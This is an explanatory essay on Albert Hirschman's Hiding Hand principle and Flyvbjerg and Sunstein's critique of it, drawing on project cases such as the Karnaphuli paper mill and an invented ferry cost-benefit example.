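# Hirschman's Hiding Hand and whether underestimating difficulty helps projects

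## What is the dispute about?

The Hiding Hand is the economist Albert O. Hirschman's name for whatever conceals a project's difficulties from planners who also underrate their own ability to solve them. Hirschman introduced it in 1967, in the book *Development Projects Observed* and in a magazine article, *The principle of the hiding hand*. Economists and planning scholars still argue over whether underestimating a project's cost is a good thing when an accurate estimate would have stopped the project and it turned out well.

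Hirschman thought that underestimating a project's difficulty sometimes helps, because people who are stuck with an unexpected problem may solve it in ways they could not have foreseen. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, disagreed. In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016), they argued that such solutions are the exception, and that planners who underestimate costs usually overestimate benefits too.

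### Hirschman and the eleven projects

Hirschman (1915–2012) fled Berlin during the rise of Nazism and later helped other refugees escape occupied France. Sunstein (2014), in *Albert Hirschman's Hiding Hand*, wonders whether the idea owes something to that life, which included escapes nobody could have planned. By the mid-1960s Hirschman was an established development economist who had written *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958) and then a study of how Chile, Colombia and Brazil had dealt with inflation, land tenure and regional imbalance. His 1967 book completed what its publisher, Brookings, calls a trilogy on development.

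Hirschman's study examined a set of projects that the World Bank had financed. The Bank had concentrated on development projects since its founding in 1944, yet it had no unit for evaluating them until the early 1970s. According to Alacevich in *Visualizing Uncertainties*, its staff therefore had high hopes for the study, but many found the conclusions impractical.

They had perhaps wanted a different book. Hirschman, in the *Introduction*, explains that he and the Bank's staff chose the projects on two criteria: the group had to cover a spread of economic sectors and regions, and each project had to have a long history, if possible with several years of operation. He worked through the records in Washington in 1964–65 and then went into the field, spending two to five weeks on each project. There were eleven:

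- electric power in El Salvador and Uganda
- irrigation in Peru, Thailand and southern Italy
- highways in Ecuador and railways in Nigeria
- pasture improvement in Uruguay
- a river valley scheme in India
- a pulp and paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh
- telephones and telegraphs in Ethiopia

None of the eleven projects had escaped serious trouble. Hirschman concluded that all projects are full of problems and differ only in how well those problems are overcome. He made no special effort to add up each project's costs and benefits or to rank the eleven by results. He argued that a new project combines situations from various old ones, so a planner learns more from studying those situations than from an overall grade for each old project. He presented the Hiding Hand in the first chapter, which he described as more speculative than the rest and asked readers to treat as a prologue.

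### From 1967 to 2025

The prologue became the famous part of the book. Irving Kristol, who edited the magazine *The Public Interest* with Daniel Bell, helped Hirschman turn it into a more readable article. According to Flyvbjerg's *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, the article was immediately influential, while the book was at first "a bit of a flop". One admirer, Andy Kamarck, the head of the World Bank's economics department, wrote to Hirschman that if lenders had always used modern appraisal methods, much existing development would never have happened.

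In 2015 Brookings reissued the book with a new foreword by Sunstein, who admired the idea, calling it the benevolent hiding hand, but added that it has an "evil twin". This is the malevolent hiding hand, in which the difficulties are just as hidden but people don't find enough creativity to overcome them. Flyvbjerg took up that remark in both 2016 papers. In the one he wrote alone, published in *World Development*, he ran the first statistical test of Hirschman's principle, on 2,062 projects, and rejected the principle outright. In the *Social Research* paper, which also drew on 2,062 projects, he and Sunstein argued that the malevolent hiding hand is the usual case.

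*World Development* published three rejoinders to Flyvbjerg in 2018. Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, objected to judging a qualitative scholar by a large statistical sample. Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, conceded that Hirschman had argued the case "less than well" but thought much of his approach worth keeping. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, accused Flyvbjerg of testing a straw man and reported that Hirschman's pattern prevailed in a sample of 161 World Bank projects. Flyvbjerg (2018) replied to all three in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* and conceded very little.

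The dispute has continued since then, with smaller samples. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023), in *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, examined 43 dams and found the benevolent pattern more common than the malevolent one. Other researchers take neither side. *Exploring and Advancing the Fifth Hand Principle of Project Behavior* (2025) describes a Danish tax authority project in which both patterns occurred together, and Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues, in *The C-BA method* (2025), argue that neither explanation completely dominates.

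### The measures, on an invented ferry

The later studies rely on a few measures, which are easiest to follow in a made-up example. A small town plans a ferry. It expects the boat and landing to cost $10 million, payable at the start, and to bring benefits of $3 million at the end of each year for five years, after which the boat will be scrap. The table compares this plan with two possible outcomes. In both, the harbour turns out to need dredging, which raises the cost to $14 million. In the first, the ferry also attracts slightly fewer passengers than expected. In the second, the manager, desperate for income, discovers that local farmers will pay to ship produce.

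| | Plan | Few passengers | Freight found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10.0m | $14.0m | $14.0m |
| Benefit per year | $3.0m | $2.7m | $4.5m |
| Five years' benefits, discounted at 5% a year | $13.0m | $11.7m | $19.5m |
| Cost ratio | | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Benefit ratio | | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.39 |
| Net present value | +$3.0m | −$2.3m | +$5.5m |

The *cost ratio* is actual cost divided by estimated cost, adjusted for inflation, so 1.40 is a 40 percent overrun. The *benefit ratio* is actual benefit divided by estimated benefit, so 0.90 is a 10 percent shortfall. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein call these ratios "cost overrun" and "benefit overrun", which can be confusing because a "benefit overrun" below 1 is a shortfall. They use the estimate in force on the date of the decision to build.

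To tell whether the ferry was worth having, the town needs total benefits and total costs, which neither ratio gives. The *benefit-cost ratio* divides all the benefits by all the costs, planned or actual, and a project pays for itself when the result is above 1. *Net present value* subtracts the costs from the benefits after discounting later sums to a common date. A dollar in five years is worth less than a dollar today, so five payments of $3 million come to $13 million, not $15 million.

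If the town had known that the ferry would cost $14 million, while still expecting $3 million a year, it would have calculated a net present value of about minus $1 million and dropped the plan. If there was freight to be found, dropping the plan would have lost the town a ferry worth $5.5 million, so the hiding hand was benevolent. If there wasn't, dropping it would have saved $2.3 million, so the hiding hand was malevolent. The town could not have known which case applied on the day it decided.

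The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to expect one's own project to go better than similar projects have gone. If the town knows that every neighbouring town's ferry ran a third over budget and still estimates its own at $10 million, it has committed the fallacy. Psychologists first applied the term to how long tasks take, and Flyvbjerg and Sunstein extend it to costs and benefits.

*Sampling on the dependent variable* means choosing cases by their outcome and then drawing conclusions about what causes that outcome. For example, a researcher might visit only ferries that are still running, learn that all their planners were wildly optimistic, and conclude that optimism makes ferries succeed. The planners of ferries that went bankrupt may have been just as optimistic, but the researcher didn't interview them. Sunstein's foreword makes the same point with entrepreneurs and suggests that an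 "uncharitable" reader would find this mistake in Hirschman, while Flyvbjerg accuses Hirschman of it outright.

Even with good figures, people can disagree about what makes a project a success. *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle*, a post on the blog Conversable Economist, quotes Flyvbjerg on the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France. Trains run through it quickly and passengers like it, but construction cost 80 percent more than planned, revenues have been half of the forecast, and Flyvbjerg puts the loss to the British economy at $17.8 billion. The tunnel works as a transport link but is a failure by net present value. Hirschman did not judge projects by financial return alone. He would have ranked a project that had struggled and survived above an untroubled one with a similar return, because people who get through trouble learn to take risks.

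### Three claims

Much of the argument is hard to follow because its participants run together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The first claim is that people underestimate how difficult their projects will be. Hirschman and Flyvbjerg largely agree on this. Hirschman asserted it, and Flyvbjerg and Sunstein rely on the planning fallacy, which is much the same idea. However, Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins cite critics who question the evidence for the planning fallacy and hold that projects suffer from pessimism as well as optimism.

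The second claim is that some good projects start only because of the underestimate. Hirschman took it in part from the economic historian John Sawyer, who in 1952 described great American ventures of the early nineteenth century that, in his judgement, nobody would have begun had they known the true investment. The claim is harder to establish than it looks because it is about what would have happened without the underestimate. If the ferry had cost $12 million, an honest estimate would still have shown a gain of about $1 million, and the town would have gone ahead anyway. So a project that ran over budget and then did better than anyone expected supports the claim only if one can also show that knowing the true cost would have stopped it.

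The claim also depends on a second mistake, which is planners' low opinion of their own inventiveness. Hirschman said explicitly that underestimating difficulty is useful because it offsets this low opinion. A town that foresaw both the dredging and the freight would have built the ferry anyway.

The third claim is that planners as a group do better by underestimating difficulties than they would without the error. Judging it requires weighing the ventures that the error rightly started against those it wrongly started. Hirschman wrote that because we necessarily underestimate our creativity, it is "desirable" to underestimate difficulties to a similar extent, and he suggested that this might be a general principle of action. But in the same article he warned that people who need such a crutch are more likely to commit major errors, and that praise of folly "always needs to be narrowly circumscribed".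 He also limited the benefit of ignorance to "some, though not all" of the troubled projects he described. Flyvbjerg's quotation of the parallel passage in the book has an ellipsis at that point.

People can easily slide from the second claim to the third. Flyvbjerg's example is Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, who defended a transit terminal some $300 million over budget by writing that if people knew the real cost from the start, "nothing would ever be approved". Flyvbjerg takes this to be the essence of Hirschman's argument. But Brown also wrote that "we" had always known the first estimate was too low, so he was describing a way to sell the project, not ignorance of its cost. And even if Brown is right that true figures would prevent any project from being approved, that doesn't show that every project deserved approval.

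The dispute is mainly about the second and third claims, and the two sides disagree less about the second than their tone suggests. In the 2018 reply, Flyvbjerg agreed that benefits sometimes exceed costs in the way Hirschman described, but said the real question was whether this is "typical". Hirschman used that word in the book, but in a sentence about why people take on new tasks, not how often those tasks end well.

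Whether the third claim is true depends heavily on how often rescues happen, but also on how large the gains and losses are. In the invented case, a region with two failed ferries for every one that found freight would still gain a little under $1 million overall. With three failures for every rescue, it would lose about $1.4 million.

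## How is not knowing the difficulties supposed to help a project?

Hirschman began the 1967 essay with a paper mill that ran out of bamboo. Pakistan's state Industrial Development Corporation planned the mill, on the Karnaphuli river in East Pakistan, to use bamboo from the forests of the Chittagong Hill Tracts upstream. According to Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, it was the biggest in Asia at the time. The mill had a difficult start after opening in 1953, but by the time a private company took over in 1959, its managers had made good progress with the early technical problems.

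Soon afterwards the bamboo flowered. By Hirschman's account this happens only once every 50 to 70 years, and the variety that supplied about 85 percent of the mill's raw material died after flowering. People knew that bamboo does this and grows back from seed, but they discovered that the dead stems fell apart on the journey down the river, which made them useless for pulp. They also discovered that the new shoots would need several years to reach a usable size.

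So in its seventh year the mill needed a new supply of raw material. The managers first imported pulp, which was expensive. Then they set up an organisation to collect bamboo from villages all over East Pakistan, where boats could carry it cheaply, and cut other timber in the Hill Tracts. They also started research into fast-growing plants that might replace some of the bamboo, and got permission to plant six square miles with the most promising ones. Hirschman thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply than before, though this had not yet happened when he wrote. The mill later became "a disastrous development failure", as one of Flyvbjerg's critics put it in a phrase that Flyvbjerg quotes with approval.

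Hirschman called the flowering "probably unforeseeable", but some people nearby did foresee it. Mongabay India's *Rodents boom when bamboo blooms with no solution in sight* (2026) reports that in 1958 the council of the Mizo district, just across the Indian border, warned the government of Assam that a famine was coming. Rats multiply when the bamboo there seeds, and then they eat the crops. The Mizos expect such a famine about every 48 years, and the previous great flowering, in 1911, had covered the Chittagong hills too. The mill's planners could probably have learned roughly when to expect trouble by asking, though perhaps not what dead bamboo does in a river. So a difficulty can be hidden because nobody could have known of it, or only because nobody looked. Hirschman's argument doesn't distinguish between the two, although planners have some control over the second.

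### From luck to a principle

Hirschman wrote that the mill looked "lucky" in hindsight. Its planners had badly overestimated the supply of bamboo, and they escaped the consequences only because there were substitutes they had also overlooked. He wanted to know whether there is a reason such errors occur together.

Hirschman had seen something similar in irrigation. Engineers often find that a river holds too little water for everything the plan promised, and then get more by sinking wells, building dams upstream or diverting another river. In Peru, political changes and second thoughts held up the San Lorenzo irrigation scheme for years, but the second thoughts also turned it into a trial of small family farms for people who had owned no land, and it trained officials who could repeat it elsewhere. Hirschman concluded that every project starts with unsuspected threats and unsuspected remedies,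 and that the remedies may partly or wholly offset the threats. He admitted that this much was "almost trite".

The argument that turns it into a principle has four steps:

1. Creativity always comes as a surprise. Nobody can count on an idea they haven't had yet, so planners leave it out of their estimates.
2. Planners who see a difficulty with no known solution therefore treat it as insoluble, and they refuse some projects that people would in fact have managed.
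3. If the planners don't see the difficulty, or think it is minor, they go ahead.
4. By the time the difficulty appears, people have committed too much to walk away. They look hard for a solution and, in Hirschman's words, "sometimes even succeed".

If planners did not make the mistake in the first two steps, hiding difficulties from them could only lead them into bad projects. According to Flyvbjerg, Hirschman first called the idea the "theory of providential ignorance".

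People sometimes take on a task knowing that it needs an idea nobody has had, as research laboratories usually do. Hirschman allowed for this by saying that difficulties need less concealment from planners in developed countries, where invention has become routine, and more where people have little practice in solving problems and little confidence that they can. His argument is therefore strongest for an inexperienced ministry and weakest for an organisation whose ordinary business is inventing things.

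The fourth step can also fail, since people may search hard and find nothing. In the book version, which Flyvbjerg quotes, Hirschman warned that trouble "by itself" is not enough to produce a creative response. Neither the essay's four steps nor this warning shows how often people do find a solution.

Hirschman also made a claim about memory that makes the principle harder to check. He wrote that people who stumble into a success tend to retell it as though they had known the difficulties all along and bravely taken them on. We are more willing to believe that our ancestors stumbled into wars than into progress, and he pointed out that people commonly speak of falling into error but never of falling into truth. If he was right, a researcher who interviews successful planners will hear too little about their ignorance. But this also gives a defender of the principle an easy way to dismiss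 any planner who truthfully says the difficulties were clear from the start.

### What Sawyer had left unexplained

John Sawyer had already described half of this in a 1952 study. In his account, the canals, railways and roads he studied got started because their promoters had grossly underestimated the cost, and survived because the promoters had underestimated demand by at least as much. Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, counts ten to fifteen cases in Sawyer's study, including the Welland Canal between Lake Erie and Lake Ontario, the Middlesex Canal, and the Troy and Greenfield Railroad.

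Sawyer called his study a "marginal and distinctly limited note" about a special kind of case, and said that it left out the failures. He had picked projects in which higher demand than expected made up for higher costs than expected, so his examples could show that such projects exist but not that they are common.

Hirschman complained instead that Sawyer never explained why people who are too hopeful about costs should be too gloomy about demand. He called the underestimated benefit in Sawyer's theory a *deus ex machina*, arriving from nowhere to save the project. Hirschman replaced it with planners' low opinion of their own ability to solve problems. That is easier to understand because it follows from the first step of the argument. If creativity is always a surprise, planners will underestimate it regularly, not just by luck.

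This is an improvement, but it doesn't explain all of Sawyer's cases. Suppose a canal costs twice the estimate but still covers its costs because the towns along it grow faster than anyone expected. Its managers have solved nothing, and they would have had the extra traffic even if the canal had cost what they planned. Hirschman's account fits better where trouble makes people look for something they would otherwise have missed, as with the mill's substitutes for bamboo or the freight in the invented ferry example. Showing that the Hiding Hand was at work therefore requires evidence of where the benefit came from, not just that a large benefit followed a large overrun.

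### Why the trouble has to come late

For the mechanism to work, people must be thoroughly "caught" before the difficulties appear. Hirschman meant that they have already put a lot of money, time and energy into the project and staked their reputations on it. He thought that, within limits, their willingness to attack a problem is roughly proportional to the effort they have already put in. A problem that would end a project in its first months may get solved if it appears in the fifth year. He knew this sounded strange to people who had learned from medicine that early diagnosis is best.

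He illustrated it with two colonial schemes that began at the same time in East Africa: the Groundnut Scheme, a plan to grow peanuts, and the Owen Falls hydroelectric station in Uganda. The same sort of administrator ran both, with the same illusions about development, and both got into similar financial trouble early on. The government abandoned the Groundnut Scheme after a few years, and Hirschman found that nothing remained of it. Owen Falls had been built to last, and it stayed. When the industrial boom its planners expected nearby didn't come, the Uganda Electricity Board built transmission lines and sold the power to Kenya, and later to smaller industries and towns across Uganda. After many lean years, the station was going to need more generating capacity.

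The comparison is suggestive evidence at best. A dam and a peanut farm differ in many ways besides when their troubles appear, and Hirschman himself says that both had financial troubles early. Owen Falls may have survived simply because a finished dam keeps producing electricity at little extra cost, while a farm has to be planted again every year.

It can make sense to finish a project that was a mistake to start, as the invented ferry shows. Suppose the dredging raises the cost from $10 million to $14 million, while the expected benefits are still worth $13 million. If the town learns this after spending $1 million, it must spend another $13 million to get $13 million in benefits, so it gains nothing by continuing. If it learns this after spending $10 million, it needs to spend only $4 million more to get the same benefits, so it should continue, even though the ferry as a whole will lose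 $1 million.

Hirschman made the same admission about Owen Falls. He wrote that later administrators were right to treat the early costs as sunk, but that the station's survival did not vindicate the original decision to build it, and the whole project might still deserve a poor rating. He accepted that people risk throwing good money after bad on slow projects, but argued that quick projects carry the opposite danger, that people will give up on something that looks bad when a serious rescue effort could have made it good.

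Hirschman thought that most agricultural projects run into trouble soon after they start, so attempts to save them are half-hearted. He said this happened to many colonization schemes in Latin America and Africa. Factories have an advantage even before planners decide, because they look as though they could be built anywhere. A school or a farm obviously has to suit its surroundings, and planners can see the work that this will take. So the Hiding Hand affects which projects planners choose as well as how many, and it favours those whose difficulties are easy to overlook, which are not necessarily the best ones.

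Hirschman's advice for projects with early troubles was to give them to an agency with a long-term commitment to their success, and to run them as experiments that start small and grow. The Uruguayan pasture project did both, and he credited its survival to this. His advice doesn't require anyone to be ignorant of the difficulties. A patient agency that expects trouble can keep a good project alive even when it could still back out.

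### Two ways to make a hard project look easy

Difficulties can be hidden by accident, but Hirschman also thought that promoters had long been dimly aware of the Hiding Hand principle and had found ways to make daunting projects look attractive.

In one of these methods, which he called *pseudo-imitation*, the promoter presents a new and difficult project as a straightforward copy of something that has already worked elsewhere. After the Second World War the favourite model was the Tennessee Valley Authority, or TVA, the American government agency that had dammed the Tennessee River for electricity and flood control. Promoters presented river schemes in Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Iran and India as true copies of it, preferably certified by David Lilienthal, who had once run the agency. Hirschman remarked that two river valleys differ far more than two Coca-Cola bottling plants, but the comparison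 with the TVA gave the impression that everything would go smoothly. He thought it a pity that promoters regularly took ventures that were 90 percent local initiative and 10 percent imitation and presented them to the public with those figures reversed. Still, it seemed that some projects could not be sold any other way.

If a task is too obviously new for anyone to call it a copy, the promoter can draw up a *pseudo-comprehensive program*, which dismisses earlier efforts as piecemeal and offers a plan so broad that it seems to cover everything. The Uruguayan project began this way. Its official aim was to carry out a 1951 report by the World Bank and the United Nations, which recommended fences, tree planting, legumes, fertiliser, silage, irrigation, weed control, and measures on animal disease, transport and price policy, among much else. Many of these proposals were old and had long failed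 to take hold in Uruguayan farming because nobody had yet made the technical and organisational breakthroughs they needed. The report gave the impression that the experts already had the answers, which now only had to be carried out.

Hirschman thought the breadth of such a plan hides the experts' ignorance, since they would propose something much narrower if they knew the cure. A long list also gives them an excuse if the plan fails, because nobody can carry out every item and they can blame the ones left undone. He accepted that some problems need action on several fronts at once, but thought an honest plan for this could be recognised because it spells out how the parts depend on each other and keeps their number down. His example was a 1964 plan for an industrial centre in southern Italy, whose planners worked out the limited set of suppliers and services that a particular group of new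 mechanical industries would need.

Pseudo-imitation makes a project look easier than it is. Planners who present a pseudo-comprehensive program seem better informed than they are.

They also make it harder to say who is deceiving whom. Hirschman wrote of planners who are tricked into a program and learn its real difficulties only gradually, and at the end of the essay he spoke of self-deception. But a promoter who uses the TVA to sell a dam may know that the dam is nothing like the TVA. This is *strategic misrepresentation*, deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to win approval. It could still push a timid ministry into a good project. However, Hirschman assumed that the two underestimates would be roughly similar in size, and nothing in his account ensures this. A promoter who wants approval has reason to hide as much as possible, whether or not the ministry is timid.

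### A crutch, to be thrown away

Hirschman called both methods "crutches" that let planners go ahead before they are confident enough to look honestly at a project's risks. Once they have coped with the difficulties, planners should be able to judge the next project more soberly and do without the crutch. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein quote a blunter version from his field notes: "You have to do all these fool things before you do the sensible things".

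This was his reply to the common view that poor countries could not develop until they had people willing to take risks. In the book's introduction, Hirschman explained that he meant the chapter on the Hiding Hand to answer a preliminary question. If a country can change through what it does, in spite of what it is, what gets it to start? His answer was that people can take risks without intending to and become risk-takers as a result, so the supposed precondition for development appears after development has begun.

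But Hirschman wrote that learning about risk by underestimating difficulties has "grave dangers", and that planners have to be rather lucky for the Hiding Hand to lead them to problems they can solve. Planners who still need the Hiding Hand cannot yet tell an acceptable risk from an unacceptable one, so he wanted them to outgrow it as quickly as possible.

He also worried that the methods might become a habit, and that promoters might go on disguising new ventures as copies long after anyone needs the disguise. The disguise can also weaken the lesson, because people who believe they copied a foreign model will credit the model for their success and gain less confidence in themselves. Similarly, when a comprehensive program succeeds, it usually does so by dropping many of its original aims, and the public, which remembers the promises, vaguely feels that it failed. These are serious problems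 for the argument, since most of the long-run benefit was supposed to come from what planners learn about themselves. If the concealment keeps them from learning it, they are no better prepared for the next project.

### When exaggerated benefits do the same work

Near the end of the essay, Hirschman gave the Hiding Hand "limited praise" for offsetting planners' low opinion of their own inventiveness. If the difficulties were visible, he argued, planners with the same lack of confidence would overestimate the costs and turn down feasible projects unless something else pushed them forward, which exaggerating the benefits could do.

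Hirschman had in mind projects that need a painful political decision at the start, such as reorganising a government department against the wishes of the people who profit from it. Nobody can hide that kind of difficulty, so reformers promise a great deal instead. He thought this was why large social undertakings so often come with the promise of some sort of Utopia.

Hirschman discussed two writers who had defended such promises. The French theorist Georges Sorel believed that people are too weak-willed to move forward without inspiring myths, and warned against ever comparing the results with what people had pictured beforehand. Hirschman much preferred the Polish philosopher Leszek Kolakowski, who described a caravan in the desert that sees a mirage of beautiful lands. The travellers struggle on towards it and reach a tiny waterhole, which saves their lives. If they had seen only the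 distance to the waterhole, they would have given up and died.

Hirschman also concluded from the mirage that people may find it hard to imagine partial success. Reformers may promise Utopia because they can't picture the modest, compromised improvement they are likely to get. He therefore accepted that exaggerated benefits could be useful when inexperienced people overrate the difficulties or when they cannot picture limited progress. In both cases, he wanted the exaggeration to be temporary too.

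The caravan example makes the argument look stronger than it is. The travellers will die if they stop, so a mirage that keeps them walking can't leave them worse off. A government considering a dam can usually spend the money on something else, and if it exaggerates the dam's benefits, it may pass over a better project.

Hirschman wrote that exaggerating a project's benefits is at least as common as underestimating its costs, and that the two together have "often led to disaster", from bankruptcies to ruinous wars. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein later put this combination at the centre of the malevolent hiding hand. Flyvbjerg has criticised Hirschman and Sawyer for the "odd" assumption that planners are optimistic about costs and pessimistic about benefits. This fits Sawyer's chosen cases well enough, but Hirschman's planners are pessimistic about their own ability to solve problems, and may be wildly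 optimistic about the finished project's benefits. When they are, the hidden costs and inflated benefits both encourage them to approve the project, and only their lack of confidence holds them back.

Hirschman ended the essay hoping that describing these self-deceptions would persuade planners to give them up as soon as they could.

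## How good was Hirschman's own evidence?

Hirschman visited eleven projects but based the Hiding Hand on three of them: the Karnaphuli paper mill, the San Lorenzo irrigation scheme and the Uruguayan pasture project. He then wrote that knowing the difficulties in advance would have been unfortunate in "some, though not all, of these cases", which means at most two of the three.

### Which projects he could have found

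Hirschman wanted projects with several years of operation behind them, because he was studying how projects behave over time. This requirement was sensible, but it ruled out nearly every venture that had collapsed during construction or soon after opening. Those are the clearest cases of planners missing a difficulty that nobody later solved. The Groundnut Scheme, which Hirschman used in the essay as a contrast, was abandoned after a few years and so could not have been one of his eleven projects.

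In the introduction to the book, Hirschman conceded that critics could call his sample "highly biased", since the World Bank had high standards and picked only the best ventures. He answered that all eleven projects had run into serious problems. This addresses the concern that the Bank's projects were too easy, but not the concern about survivorship bias, since a troubled project can still be in the sample only because it lasted.

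The bias does less harm to the rest of the book. Most of it compares types of project, such as railways, where the organisation that builds the line usually runs the trains too, and highways, where independent owners run the trucks. For that, a varied sample is more useful than a representative one. But the Hiding Hand is about the decision to start. To test it, Hirschman would have needed the projects that people started and gave up, as well as the ones they turned down because they saw the difficulties too clearly, which left no site for him to visit.

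According to Flyvbjerg, Bank officials encouraged Hirschman to study more projects, but he wanted to see each one and do the interviews himself, so he kept to eleven.

### What the managers told him

Jeremy Adelman, a historian at Princeton, went through Hirschman's field notes for the biography *Worldly Philosopher* (2013), and Flyvbjerg relies heavily on his findings. The "running theme" among the managers Hirschman interviewed was that their projects had "failed". Hirschman struggled to make sense of his observations, partly because so many projects seemed to be special cases. He also tended to be more hopeful than the people he interviewed, and Adelman writes that finding silver linings was becoming "an occupational habit". Adelman was not hostile to the Hiding Hand and later defended it against Flyvbjerg.

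Managers who call their project a failure may only mean that it missed its targets, and Hirschman was entitled to use a different standard. Flyvbjerg accepts that looking for success where others see failure can be legitimate, "perhaps even ingenious", as long as the researcher is open about it, but he complains that Hirschman wasn't. Hirschman tells readers in the introduction that all eleven projects had serious problems, which is much milder than saying that the people running them often considered them failures.

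Hirschman attributed successful planners' claims of foresight to vanity. He could likewise have attributed the managers' gloom to the promises that even a successful comprehensive program drops. Each explanation is plausible, but together they let a researcher discount both managers who complain and managers who boast, leaving mostly the researcher's own impressions as evidence.

Two colleagues, Charles Lindblom and Walter Salant, warned Hirschman. Lindblom was a Yale political scientist who had gone on an earlier field trip with him. Salant, of Brookings, wrote privately that the analysis was one-sided because it covered only cases in which people had underestimated both the difficulties and their ability to solve them. It left out planners who underestimated the difficulties but had no hidden ability to draw on, and whose projects also go ahead but then stay in trouble.

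Hirschman privately agreed with Salant. He said he had wanted "to emphasize unexpected successes", to show how the Hiding Hand might get cautious people to act. Flyvbjerg takes this as an admission about how Hirschman sampled projects and collected data. His words could also mean that he visited a mixed group of projects and the bias entered only when he chose which stories to tell. This reading fits the published criteria, which don't mention success, and the contents list of the Brookings reissue, which includes a section called "A Failure in Nigeria". But it adds little support for the Hiding Hand, because he still generalises in the essay from the stories he chose.

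In a new preface to the book in 1995, titled "A Hidden Ambition", Hirschman described a "hidden agenda", which was "to celebrate, to 'sing' the epic adventure of development". This makes the managers' complaints more important, because they are the evidence an author with this aim would be most likely to play down. The agenda doesn't prove any particular fact in the book wrong.

### What became of the paper mill

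Hirschman wrote only that the bamboo crisis "may in the end" give the mill a more varied supply of raw material. Later admirers treated this possibility as fact. The American Conservative's *The Genius Of Albert O. Hirschman* quotes a 2013 *New Yorker* essay in which Malcolm Gladwell describes the supply as already more varied and the mill as more valuable because of the crisis.

The mill did survive. The new state nationalised it after Bangladesh became independent in 1971, but accounts of its finances in the 1970s conflict. Flyvbjerg writes that it lost money throughout the decade and became a drag on the national economy. Paper Market, a trade site, reports that it ran efficiently for 25 to 30 years after 1953 and earned significant profits, which would include most of the 1970s. Neither gives yearly figures, so it is hard to know which to believe.

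The sources do not conflict about the later decades. Hasan (2019), in *Is Karnaphuli Paper Mills going bust?*, reports that the mill held a good share of the market until the 1990s and then lost it to private companies. He blames old machinery and a shortage of technical staff. Paper Market reports losses of about 4.5 billion taka over ten years. The mill was built to make 30,000 tonnes of paper a year, but BizData Insights' *Karnaphuli Paper Mill Plans Tk 36,000 Crore Revival Investment* gives recent output as 2,000 to 6,000 tonnes.

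Raw material also became a problem again. The Daily Star's *Artificial crisis of bamboo cuts production* describes a dispute in which suppliers stockpiled bamboo near the mill and asked more than it would pay. Six tenders failed and two units shut down. Packaging Gateway reports that the mill has more recently stopped collecting local bamboo and trees and depends on waste paper and imported pulp. Imported pulp was the expensive stopgap that the managers of the early 1960s were trying to get away from. The mill still often runs short. In 2024 it stopped for about two months because it had no raw materials, according to the Daily Observer's *Karnafuli Paper Mills resumes production after 2 months* (2024). It was still making paper in December 2025, when BSS's *Karnaphuli Paper Mill resumes production after 4-day shutdown* (2025) reported a restart after a fault at the pump house.

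It would be unfair to blame all this on the decision to build the mill or on the bamboo. In The Daily Star's *Poor management to blame for losses*, the chairman of a parliamentary committee blamed mismanagement. The mill's owner, the Bangladesh Chemical Industries Corporation, has had similar trouble elsewhere. Bangladesh's industry minister told parliament in November 2026 that the corporation had closed 15 of its 25 enterprises and that nine of the other ten were losing money, as reported in bdnews24.com's *রাষ্ট্রায়ত্ত ৩৫ শিল্পপ্রতিষ্ঠানের ৩০টি লোকসানে* (2026). A mill in that company could fail for reasons unrelated to its raw material.

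Losses this late also count for little in net present value. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a dollar lost 40 years after opening counts as 14 cents, while a dollar lost in the 1970s counts as 28 to 44 cents. So whether the mill was worth building depends much more on its first 25 years, the period on which the accounts conflict, than on its recent decline.

I think the mill still looks like a rescue in a narrow sense, because its managers got it through the loss of the bamboo and it ran for decades afterwards. But nobody has shown that the mill was worth its cost.

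It is also unclear whether ignorance helped. Hirschman supposed that planners who knew all the difficulties would probably never have touched such a project. But planners who knew in 1953 that the bamboo might die around 1960 could have built the mill anyway and started planting other species at once. They would have had a head start of several years on the research that the managers began in a crisis.

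### The other two rescues

San Lorenzo fits the theory less well than the mill, because the second thoughts that helped to delay it also produced its main benefit, the small family farms. People took time to change their minds about the project's purpose and may have ended up with a better one, which isn't really the same as hitting a hidden obstacle and inventing a way round it. Hirschman claimed only that the new purpose offset the losses from delay "at least in part".

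The Uruguayan project fits the Hiding Hand best of the three. Getting legumes to grow in the natural grassland proved much harder than the planners had expected, and researchers and farmers gradually worked out how to do it. But Hirschman attributed the project's survival to a patient agency and a small start, neither of which depends on ignorance of the difficulties. He also wrote in 1967 that the solutions had "now started" to make the program a particular success, so he was judging it, like the mill, partly on its prospects.

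Flyvbjerg lists three projects that he says Hirschman presented as successes saved by the Hiding Hand but that turned out to be disasters. The first is the mill. The second, the Paz del Río steel mill in Colombia, was not among the eleven. The third is the 300-mile Bornu railway extension in Nigeria, which Flyvbjerg says catalysed the ethnic conflict that led to the Biafran war of 1967–70. That is a lot to attribute to one railway. It is also odd to list the railway as a supposed success, because Hirschman's book has a section about a failure in Nigeria.

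The Nigerian case is still awkward for Hirschman. According to Adelman, he was privately disturbed that he had just studied a project and failed to see that it could have such consequences. Someone who visits a project for a few weeks can hear how people dealt with past troubles but can't learn how the project will turn out.

### The Hoosac Tunnel

Hirschman also relied on Sawyer's older American cases. The most famous of these is now the Hoosac Tunnel, although Hirschman's essay doesn't name it. The tunnel was the hard part of the Troy and Greenfield Railroad and ran nearly five miles through a mountain in western Massachusetts. An engineer estimated its cost at about $2 million. Work began in 1851, the first train went through in 1875, and the final cost was more than ten times the estimate.

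In some ways this is a better example than any in Hirschman's own sample. Plausibly, nobody would have started if they had known the true cost. The difficulties also forced innovation, and the builders were among the first Americans to use compressed-air drills and nitroglycerin on a large scale.

Gladwell, who opened his *New Yorker* essay with the tunnel, argued that Massachusetts would have been far poorer without it, because it let factories in the northwest of the state ship goods west more cheaply. The tunnel did carry a lot of freight, which shows that it brought benefits but not that they repaid its cost.

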